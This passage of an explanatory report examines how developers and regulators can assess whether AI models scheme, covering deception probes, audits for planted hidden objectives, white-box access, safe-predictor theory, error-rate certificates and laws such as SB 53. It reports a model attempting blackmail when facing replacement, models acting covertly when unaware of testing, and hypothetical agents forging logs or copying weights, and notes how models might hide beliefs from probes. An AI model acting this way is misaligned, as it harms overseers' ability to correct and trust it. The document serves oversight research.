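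For that probe, the researchers replayed runs by Google's Gemini through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed GLM's activations rather than Gemini's. The results show that a probe on one model can detect signs of deception in another model's transcript, but it cannot reveal a belief that Gemini kept out of its text.

### Audits for planted objectives

Auditors start without knowing which lie to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and to conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well in training in ways the developers didn't intend. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the objective was, and three found it. According to *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, the team that could only converse with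 the model failed. This is some evidence that deeper access helps, but it comes from one model and only one team without such access, and that team may have been less skilled or less lucky.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made the comparison repeatable by using an AI agent as the investigator. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from one company. They planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods, one more severe than the other, to train the models not to confess. This made 56 models. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. An examination counted as successful if any of the investigator's ten final guesses named the planted behaviour.

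With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. It used a second model to write many fragments of text, which the target then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it on average on models with the more severe training against confession. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that people can interpret, provided little benefit overall. They helped with a planted hostility to AI regulation, raising successes from 1 to 8 of 16 runs, though the text-continuation tool reached 15.

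Sheshadri and colleagues found that an investigator could fail to make good use of the right clue from a tool. Features about the format of programming problems appeared in a model trained to cheat on coding tests, but the investigator still asked general questions about puzzles. These results therefore depend partly on the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might learn more from the same activations.

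The benchmark doesn't give a developer everything needed for a likelihood ratio, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and so it can't be used to estimate how often an investigator would accuse a harmless model. Suppose a later check could confirm every correct guess and reject every false one. On the easiest group of models, the text-continuation tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs, and a failed audit would lower a 5.3% probability of scheming to 0.7%. On the hardest group, success averaged 22.2% across the tools, and a failed audit would lower the same probability only to 4.1%. A developer cannot know which group a naturally occurring disposition would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that even their hardest models may be easier to audit than natural ones, because narrow training tends to leave concentrated traces.

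### Access that makes the tests themselves better

Internal access can also lower c, the share of models with the disposition that pass every test. If testers can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, a scheming model that would otherwise have behaved well during the tests may act as it does elsewhere. If this reduced c from 0.5 to 0.1, a run of tests with no failures would lower a 10% prior probability of the disposition to 1.1% instead of 5.3%.

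Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside evaluators should have white-box access, and reports results from Apollo's work with OpenAI on o3. Removing remarks about evaluation from the model's reasoning raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Both experiments require editing the model's reasoning partway through, which an evaluator who can only send messages and read replies cannot do.

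Apollo Research also cites Anthropic's study of its model Mythos Preview, in which estimates of how often the model was aware of being tested depended heavily on the method. The model mentioned being tested in 0.8% of cases, while methods that read its activations found unspoken awareness in 6.5%. A newer method, which turns activations into written explanations, found signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time.

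In the post, Apollo Research asks for evaluators to have a model's unedited reasoning, its activations, permission to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. It also wants outside evaluators to be able to suppress test awareness if the developer does so in its own assessments, and it proposes that governments write such access into their standards. Apollo Research tests models for the leading developers, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the experiments it describes do depend on this access.

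Suppressing test awareness also changes the model, so the developer must assume that the altered model acts as the original would in a situation it took to be real. The change might make the model confused or generally less careful, in which case extra violations would not show what the original would do. A clean result could also mislead if the suppression was partial and the model still noticed the test.

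FAR.AI favours reading activations but considers it risky to deploy an untrusted model and rely on lie detection alone to prevent harm. Linear probes find only what a model represents linearly, and researchers have done little to establish whether probes work on data unlike their training examples. A model might also learn to hide information from a probe during training. FAR.AI expects this to be harder than learning to fool a monitor that reads text, because the model needs its internal representations for its ordinary tasks. FAR.AI calls for larger experiments, and *Telling FIBS*, a paper by its own researchers, reports one.

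### Building the premise into training

The remaining number in the calculation is the prior. An assessor can use conservative Bayesian inference to work out how much prior confidence they may need, but the method doesn't provide evidence to justify that confidence. One possible source is an argument that a particular way of training is unlikely to produce a dangerous model.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes such an argument for a system that estimates the probability that statements are true. It specifies the requirements the system must meet, but not a complete algorithm. The system's training data would distinguish "this is true" from "someone wrote this", so that it learns to explain people's goals without imitating them. Training would move the predictor towards the probabilities that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would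 assign given the same data. It would never reward a prediction for what happened after people acted on it, a condition Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance.

During deployment, a guardrail would withhold any answer that the predictor predicts would raise the odds of a specified harm too much. Harmful answers could still pass the guardrail if the predictor underestimated harm in a coordinated way. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it, even with the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a set limit compared with never answering.

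Their theorem limits the probability that training produces such a predictor.

1. Group all possible predictors into bands by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the ideal answers.
2. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band under the random starting distribution, before training.
3. Let C be the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within any band.
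4. At every step of training, the probability that the predictor is dangerous is then at most C · R.

The bound holds because the dangerous share within each band is at most C · R, and the overall probability is a weighted average of those shares. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. A developer could then start from that figure instead of 10%.

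The argument depends on both numbers, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither is directly computable in practice. They expect R to be small because the harms they have in mind require many errors that fit together. In one example, a predictor serves as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm occurs only if it wrongly approves 100 critical messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000.

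They present that figure as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the errors could easily have a common cause. A single rule inside a predictor for when to understate harm might cause all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in a million in some band had such a rule, R would be at least one in a million, however many errors the harm required.

The argument that C is small relies on consequence-invariance. Training does not reward causing harm, so dangerous predictors could become more common within a band only if they happened to be associated with something training favours. A critic may worry about a hidden optimiser, a process inside the network that pursues its own goal while giving accurate predictions almost everywhere. Training selects for accuracy, and a capable optimiser might be one way to achieve it.

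Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden optimiser would have to either show up in the system's explanations or make a coherent pattern of errors about harm, which the training loss penalises. They require training to give real weight to questions about harm. But that weight applies to these questions as a group, so errors confined to a few rarely sampled ones would add little to the loss. Bengio and colleagues also concede that the network could contain beliefs that its explanations cannot express.

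If researchers trained many predictors and found that a large share of those within a narrow band of loss were dangerous, they would refute the claim that R is small. Finding no dangerous ones would not prove the claim, as Bengio and colleagues say, so a developer would still need a convincing argument about the structure of these systems.

The theorem also covers only dangers that arise from the predictor's hidden aims, not those from mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents built on top of the predictor. It would not apply to the company's coding agent if the developers had trained the agent by rewarding finished tasks, because the predictor's design forbids rewards for outcomes. The company could use such a predictor as a guardrail for the agent, as Bengio and colleagues suggest, but the agent's own disposition would be as uncertain as before.

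## Wording the claim in laws, audits and company frameworks

Regulators and customers usually see only a few sentences summarising a developer's evidence about a model. Those sentences can claim more than the evidence supports, as "the model is not scheming" did for the coding agent. A law could prevent this by specifying in advance what the developer has to show, and one proposal would make an error-rate certificate the legal standard.

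### Certificates as a legal standard

Levy and Perl (2026) note in *Bounding the Black Box* that the EU, the US and China all regulate AI according to its risks, but no major framework gives a numerical limit for acceptable risk or a technical method for checking whether a system stays within it. Developers therefore supply documents about their procedures, which contain no testable claims about the system's behaviour.

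Levy and Perl propose separating the value judgement from the measurement. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of input variations, ε, over which that limit must hold. They compare δ to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society tolerates in exchange for mobility. A statistical tool would then compute an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system would pass if the bound was at most δ.

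They propose using RoMA, a tool that Levy and other researchers had developed earlier. For a network that recognises pedestrians in camera images, it works as follows.

1. Take an image that the network classifies correctly and produce many randomly altered versions of it within the range ε, for instance with added glare.
2. For each version, record the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer.
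3. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, apply a mathematical transformation that may bring them closer to one.
4. From the fitted curve, calculate how often a wrong answer would score high enough to cause a mistake.

An extension called gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of images from one category, averages the results and uses Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin for sampling error. Neither tool needs access to the network's internals, so a regulator could easily retest a system after each update.

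Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with an automatic emergency braking system. They borrow a limit of one failure in a billion hours from aviation and divide it among glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise:

Σ ωᵢ · P(failure | εᵢ) ≤ δ,

where ωᵢ is how often the car meets condition i. If it met heavy glare 1% of the time, and glare used up the whole allowance, the failure probability in glare could be at most one in ten million. They present the example as a proof of concept and report no test results.

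A real result would be hard to get. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires more than two quintillion (2 × 10¹⁸) images, which would take over 60,000 years at a million images a second. Levy and Perl don't give this figure, but they point out that developers can calculate the sample size in advance. Levy and Perl's limit is also per hour, but the tool gives a probability per altered image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so if every misread image counted as a failure, the limit per image would be about 10⁻¹⁴.

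RoMA estimates the probability of failures it has never observed by assuming that scores follow a bell curve. But a one-in-a-billion failure lies six standard deviations from the mean, and a thousand samples can't show whether the curve fits that far out. If one altered image in 100,000 sets off a separate fault, a thousand samples have a 99% chance of missing it. The sampled scores could then fit a bell curve that implies a failure rate of one in a billion, which would be too low by a factor of 10,000. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the method can overlook a narrow but catastrophic weakness and certify an unsafe system.

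The evidence that RoMA is accurate comes from tests with much higher failure rates. In one comparison, researchers added typing errors to a language model's input and counted every possible result. RoMA estimated that the model's answer would stay the same 94.44% of the time, and the true figure was 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small if the limit is a few per cent, but it is 1.7 million times as large as a limit of one in a billion.

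The scores for typing errors often did not follow a bell curve, even after the transformation, so the estimate had no formal guarantee. In such cases Levy and Perl would let the developer choose a different range of variations whose scores do follow one, such as replacing words with similar ones, and mark the rest as uncertified. This keeps the mathematics valid, but the certificate then doesn't cover the typing errors that users will still make.

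For dangerous dispositions, what a certificate excludes matters more than the sample size. RoMA measures failures under random variation, so its certificate does not cover an attacker who searches for the worst input. A scheming model creates a similar problem because it chooses when to fail. Levy and Perl also list the governance of general-purpose models as an open problem, and the coding agent is built on such a model. Even for the braking system, gRoMA starts only from images that the network classified correctly, so a network that missed one pedestrian in 50 in perfect conditions could still pass.

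Levy and Perl cite DO-178, the standard for aircraft software, as a precedent and report that no commercial crash has been attributed to software certified under it. But the standard works through documentation and inspection at every stage of development, so its record is evidence for inspecting how people build software, which the proposal would replace with sampling.

The best part of the proposal works without RoMA. An authority could set a limit of 0.1% for the coding agent's violations and accept a clean run of 3,000 random tasks as proof, without assuming a bell curve. Anyone with the same tasks and rules could repeat the test and possibly refute the claim. For faults that are frequent and easy to recognise, this would be a real improvement on a description of procedures.

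### Do governance texts presume more than tests can show?

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), of the company Lexsi Labs, doubt that better tests of behaviour would be enough. They argue that governance texts now rely on claims, such as the absence of hidden objectives, that a clean test record cannot establish. They call a safety claim fragile, though not necessarily false, if outsiders cannot reproduce the check or if the test results do not support the claim drawn from them.

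They coded 21 governance instruments, including binding laws, voluntary codes and, as a single entry, the safety frameworks of AI companies. For each one they worked out:

- what it explicitly requires;
- what would have to be true of a model for that requirement to be meaningful;
- what evidence it accepts;
- what access to the model that evidence assumes.

They used five ascending levels of access: questioning a model, reading documents about it, partial access to its internals, full access, and a state's legal powers. They then compared the level each instrument assumes with the level outside evaluators could routinely get under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. They rated an instrument green if evaluators had enough access, amber if special arrangements could provide it, and red if the necessary access was not in use at scale.

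Seth and Sankarapu's full table has 16 amber entries and three red ones. They refer to four red entries, apparently because they double-count SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit, is partly green because it mostly concerns specific properties that outsiders can test, such as bias and robustness. The remaining entry, a United Nations resolution, has no colour.

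Seth and Sankarapu code the two laws that matter most here inconsistently. They assign the same access level for outside evaluators, behavioural tests plus documents, to Article 55 of the EU AI Act and to SB 53, the California law that followed SB 1047. Under their definition the two should therefore have the same colour, but they make Article 55 amber and SB 53 red.

Seth and Sankarapu mark SB 53 red because they assume that a report on catastrophic risk under the law would be meaningful only if the developer could establish, among other things, that the model has no hidden objectives. The colour therefore reflects what they think the law needs rather than what it requires. They also checked only four of the 21 instruments against the original text, and although SB 53 was one of the four, they wrongly state that it has no civil penalties.

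Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge the objection that many of these instruments may deliberately require accountable procedures because nobody can verify outcomes. They respond that, for the most serious risks, the legal texts contain claims that such procedures cannot establish. Whether they are right depends on the wording of those texts.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a risk that is specific to a model's high-impact capabilities and has a significant effect on the European market. According to the text in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide, *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, providers must evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes trying to make a model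 misbehave and documenting the attempt. Providers must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks. They can fulfil these duties without showing that a hidden objective is absent.

The EU AI Act lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for this purpose. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers identify risks, estimate their likelihood and severity, and decide whether they are acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, they add safeguards and repeat the process. Loss of control is one of four risks they must always assess.

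The Code comes closer to a claim about dispositions than Article 55 does. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, notes that the Code instructs providers to consider a model's propensities as well as its capabilities and affordances, meaning what its surroundings allow it to do. To reasonably judge the risk of losing control acceptable, a provider needs some view on whether the model could escape control, whether it would try, or whether safeguards would stop it.

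The company in the running example could argue that its agent has no route out of the network. It would then not need to claim anything about the agent's goals. If it argued instead that the agent would not try to get out, it would need the premises of scoring, reach, constancy and stability, and the certified 0.1% would be only the first step. In either case, the Code requires a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable, not proof that the agent isn't scheming.

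### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI laws. Most of the law's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

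Each large developer must publish a framework for managing these risks and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors and manages risks from a model that circumvents oversight inside the company. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. An accurate summary stating that the tests could not settle whether the model was scheming would appear to satisfy that requirement.

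The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the coding agent forged its logs during real work to hide an attempt to copy its weights, the company would probably have to report this within 15 days of discovering it. The company would not have to report the same behavior in a simulation designed to tempt the agent. The duty therefore depends on evidence that a disposition is present rather than absent.

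SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and this is the provision that matters most for the wording of a certificate. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A developer does not have to write "the model is not scheming", but one that did so based on a violation rate of 0.1% might have to defend that sentence as reasonable. The law may therefore discourage the kind of overstatement that Seth and Sankarapu worry about.

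The civil penalties are a modest deterrent. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, which is at most 0.2% of its annual revenue. Amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

SB 53 also lacks an earlier version's requirement for independent audits. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, that version would have required developers to undergo annual third-party audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors and report how far those assessors were involved.

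Even the abandoned audits would have checked only whether a developer had followed its own safety protocols. An auditor could have given a clean opinion on a company whose protocols never mentioned scheming, so that opinion would not have been a finding about the model.

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. That list omits incident reports, as well as the summaries of risks from internal use that large developers must send to a state office every three months by default. But developers write those documents themselves, so the complaint about the lack of independent checking is fair.

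### Company frameworks as enforceable promises

Because a large developer can be fined for failing to comply with its own framework, the wording of that framework has legal consequences. Suppose the company were large enough for SB 53 to apply and considered two promises:

- "We will deploy the agent only if the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is at most 0.1% on the current test tasks."
- "We will deploy only models that are not scheming."

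The Attorney General could check the promise about the violation rate against the test records. Nobody could show that the company had kept the promise about scheming, and evidence of a breach might appear only after an incident. A cautious lawyer might prefer a third version, "we will consider the results of our tests", which is almost impossible to break. Penalizing broken promises therefore gives companies a reason to promise less, unless a regulator also sets a minimum.

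New test results can contradict the claim in Google's April 2026 framework that less capable models could not contribute substantially to serious harm. For more capable models, Google can argue that dangerous propensities are very unlikely. "Very unlikely" could mean one in 20 or one in a million, and a certified error rate would not settle which.

Seth and Sankarapu are therefore wrong if they mean that the European and Californian texts require proof that hidden objectives are absent, but they are right that readers could easily mistake compliance for such proof. They recommend that lawmakers state what behavioural tests can establish, and set separate standards for limits on specified behaviour and for claims that hidden objectives are absent. Both recommendations are sound even if their coding is flawed.

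They also propose a pilot in which outside verifiers would reproduce evidence from a model's internals, including a probe that meets a minimum accuracy. Each claim must say that the model reliably does something in a given context, and the verifier must be able to decide from held-out cases whether it does. Their example is refusing to help with biological weapons. "The model has no hidden objective" would not qualify, so the pilot would not directly verify the kind of claim that motivates their paper.

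Seth and Sankarapu disagree with Levy and Perl about certificates less than their papers' titles suggest. They accept behavioural tests for narrow, specified properties, such as a braking camera's response to glare. They would not extend the aviation model to the most advanced AI systems, because aviation's failure modes are comparatively well understood and physics limits the conditions an aircraft can meet.

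### Rules that allow for error

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that in some cases no filter can exactly enforce a rule that a system must never produce harmful output, even if that rule looks safer than one that tolerates an error rate of 0.1%. If a model can produce any finite text, a filter that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one exists if and only if an algorithm can decide, for every text, whether it is forbidden.

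A perfect filter is easy to write for a list of banned phrases, but no algorithm can perfectly identify programs that would do something harmful when run. Adding a harmful action to the end of a harmless program creates a new program that does harm only if the original finishes. A perfect filter for harmful programs could therefore determine whether any harmless program finishes, but Alan Turing's work in the 1930s showed that no algorithm can do this.

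Amer and colleagues describe two limits of the theorem. Real models stop at a maximum length, and for any fixed length a perfect filter exists in principle, although no general method can construct one for every length. The theorem also gives no minimum for the average error, so it doesn't show that filters are ineffective in ordinary use.

Amer and colleagues recommend that rules defined by the meaning or effect of an output should instead state a tolerated error rate, the distribution of uses it covers, the adversary it assumes and who reviews the errors. The adversary has to be explicit because an average over ordinary users can hide the damage from attackers. If attackers account for a share α of uses, succeed with probability σ and cause a loss of at least λ each time, the expected loss per use is at least

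α · σ · λ.

If one use in a million comes from an attacker, half of those attacks succeed, and each success causes a $10 million loss, the expected loss is $5 per use, even if the filter never makes a mistake with anyone else. At a million uses a day, the expected loss is $5 million a day.

Amer and colleagues also warn against counting blocked outputs as harmless. A filter on a security tool might withhold an unfamiliar approach that someone needs to recognise a vulnerability. A rule that sets a tolerated rate of harmful outputs could therefore also limit how many permitted outputs the filter wrongly blocks. Otherwise, a filter could meet the rule by blocking everything.

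Rules can still be absolute when they ban specified actions. If a monitor sees every command the coding agent issues and can stop any of them, it can always block the command that switches off the log. The agent might still stop the log from recording by filling the disk, which a ban on that one command would not cover. A company could ban specific commands absolutely and set a tolerated rate for violations that take judgement to recognise.

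The rule must also specify which situations the tolerated rate covers. A rule on weight theft, for example, should limit the rate among tasks that give the agent access to the weights, because such tasks may be too rare to affect the overall rate.

### Common misreadings

The figure from gRoMA is an average over images, and readers often mistake an average for a limit on the worst case. If a network never failed on altered versions of 999 pictures of pedestrians but always failed on altered versions of one other, perhaps of a person in a wheelchair at dusk, its average failure rate would be 0.1% even though its failure rate on that picture was 100%.

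People can also easily confuse a model with the system around it. A company might certify an agent with its monitor running and then advertise the model as safe. Conversely, a reader might take GPT-6 Astra's attack rate in AISI's simulation as a fact about the public product, even though AISI measured it with some safeguards switched off.

A supplier may keep citing a certificate after changing the model that was tested. For example, it might certify its agent in March, replace the weights, and still tell a customer in September that "our agent" has a violation rate below 0.1%. SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a substantially modified model, but leaves each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides what counts as substantial.

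A low rate does not show that a model has no motive to misbehave, though people may take it that way. In a simulation Seth and Sankarapu describe, Claude Opus 4 had access to a company's email, learned that it was about to be replaced and that an executive was having an affair, and attempted blackmail. They cite another study in which controls for escalating such conflicts substantially reduced the rate of blackmail, and they conclude that the underlying propensity persists. Even if they are wrong, a model with the same goals could produce a lower rate under better controls.

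95% confidence does not mean a 95% probability that the agent is safe. Suppose companies submit 1,000 agents for testing, of which 100 never break the rules and 900 do so at a rate just above the certified limit of 0.1%. After 3,000 tasks each, all 100 of the agents that never break the rules pass, and so do about 45 of the other 900. Almost a third of the certified agents then exceed the limit, even though only about 5% of the agents over the limit passed. Levy and Perl invite a simpler version of this mistake by calling their upper bound "definitive" in the abstract, although they explain later that the true failure rate may exceed it.

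### A model certificate for the coding agent

Amer and colleagues recommend that an assurance state the rule it covers, its assumptions, the evidence, known exclusions, and who can respond to a challenge. The coding agent's assurance should also give an expiry date and list the linking premises that nobody has established. The wording below is hypothetical and adds invented details to the running example.

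> (1) The testers ran the coding agent once on each of 3,000 tasks drawn independently and at random from version 4 of the company's stock of internal coding tasks. They fixed the scoring rule and the number of tasks in advance, and this was their first attempt to certify the agent. (2) A second AI model graded every run and recorded no violations. With 95% confidence, the agent commits violations that this grader would record in at most 0.1% of tasks from the stock. The 95% is the reliability of the method, not the probability that the agent is safe. (3) People read a random 300 of the runs and found no violations. With 95% confidence, the rate of violations they would have recognised is at most 1%. (4) These results apply to the agent with the weights, prompts, tools and sampling settings in the attached record, an empty memory and no command monitor. (5) In 30 of the tasks, the agent had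 the password to the server that stores its weights. It did not copy them or start to, but with so few such tasks, it could still do so in up to 9.5% of them. (6) The results do not cover tasks unlike those in the stock or attempts by users to provoke violations, and they do not limit how much harm a single violation could do. (7) The company has not established that the scoring rule catches every harmful act, that the stock contains every kind of situation in which the agent might misbehave, or that the agent behaves in use as it did in the test. The testers did not ask the agent to break the rules, so the results do not show what it could do if it tried. The company does not claim from these results that the agent is not scheming or that it is unable to copy its weights. (8) This certificate expires 90 days after the test, or earlier if anyone changes an item in the attached record, if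 the agent starts to keep a memory or do other kinds of work, or if a reviewer finds a violation that the scoring rule missed. The head of deployment must then suspend the agent until the testers issue a new certificate.
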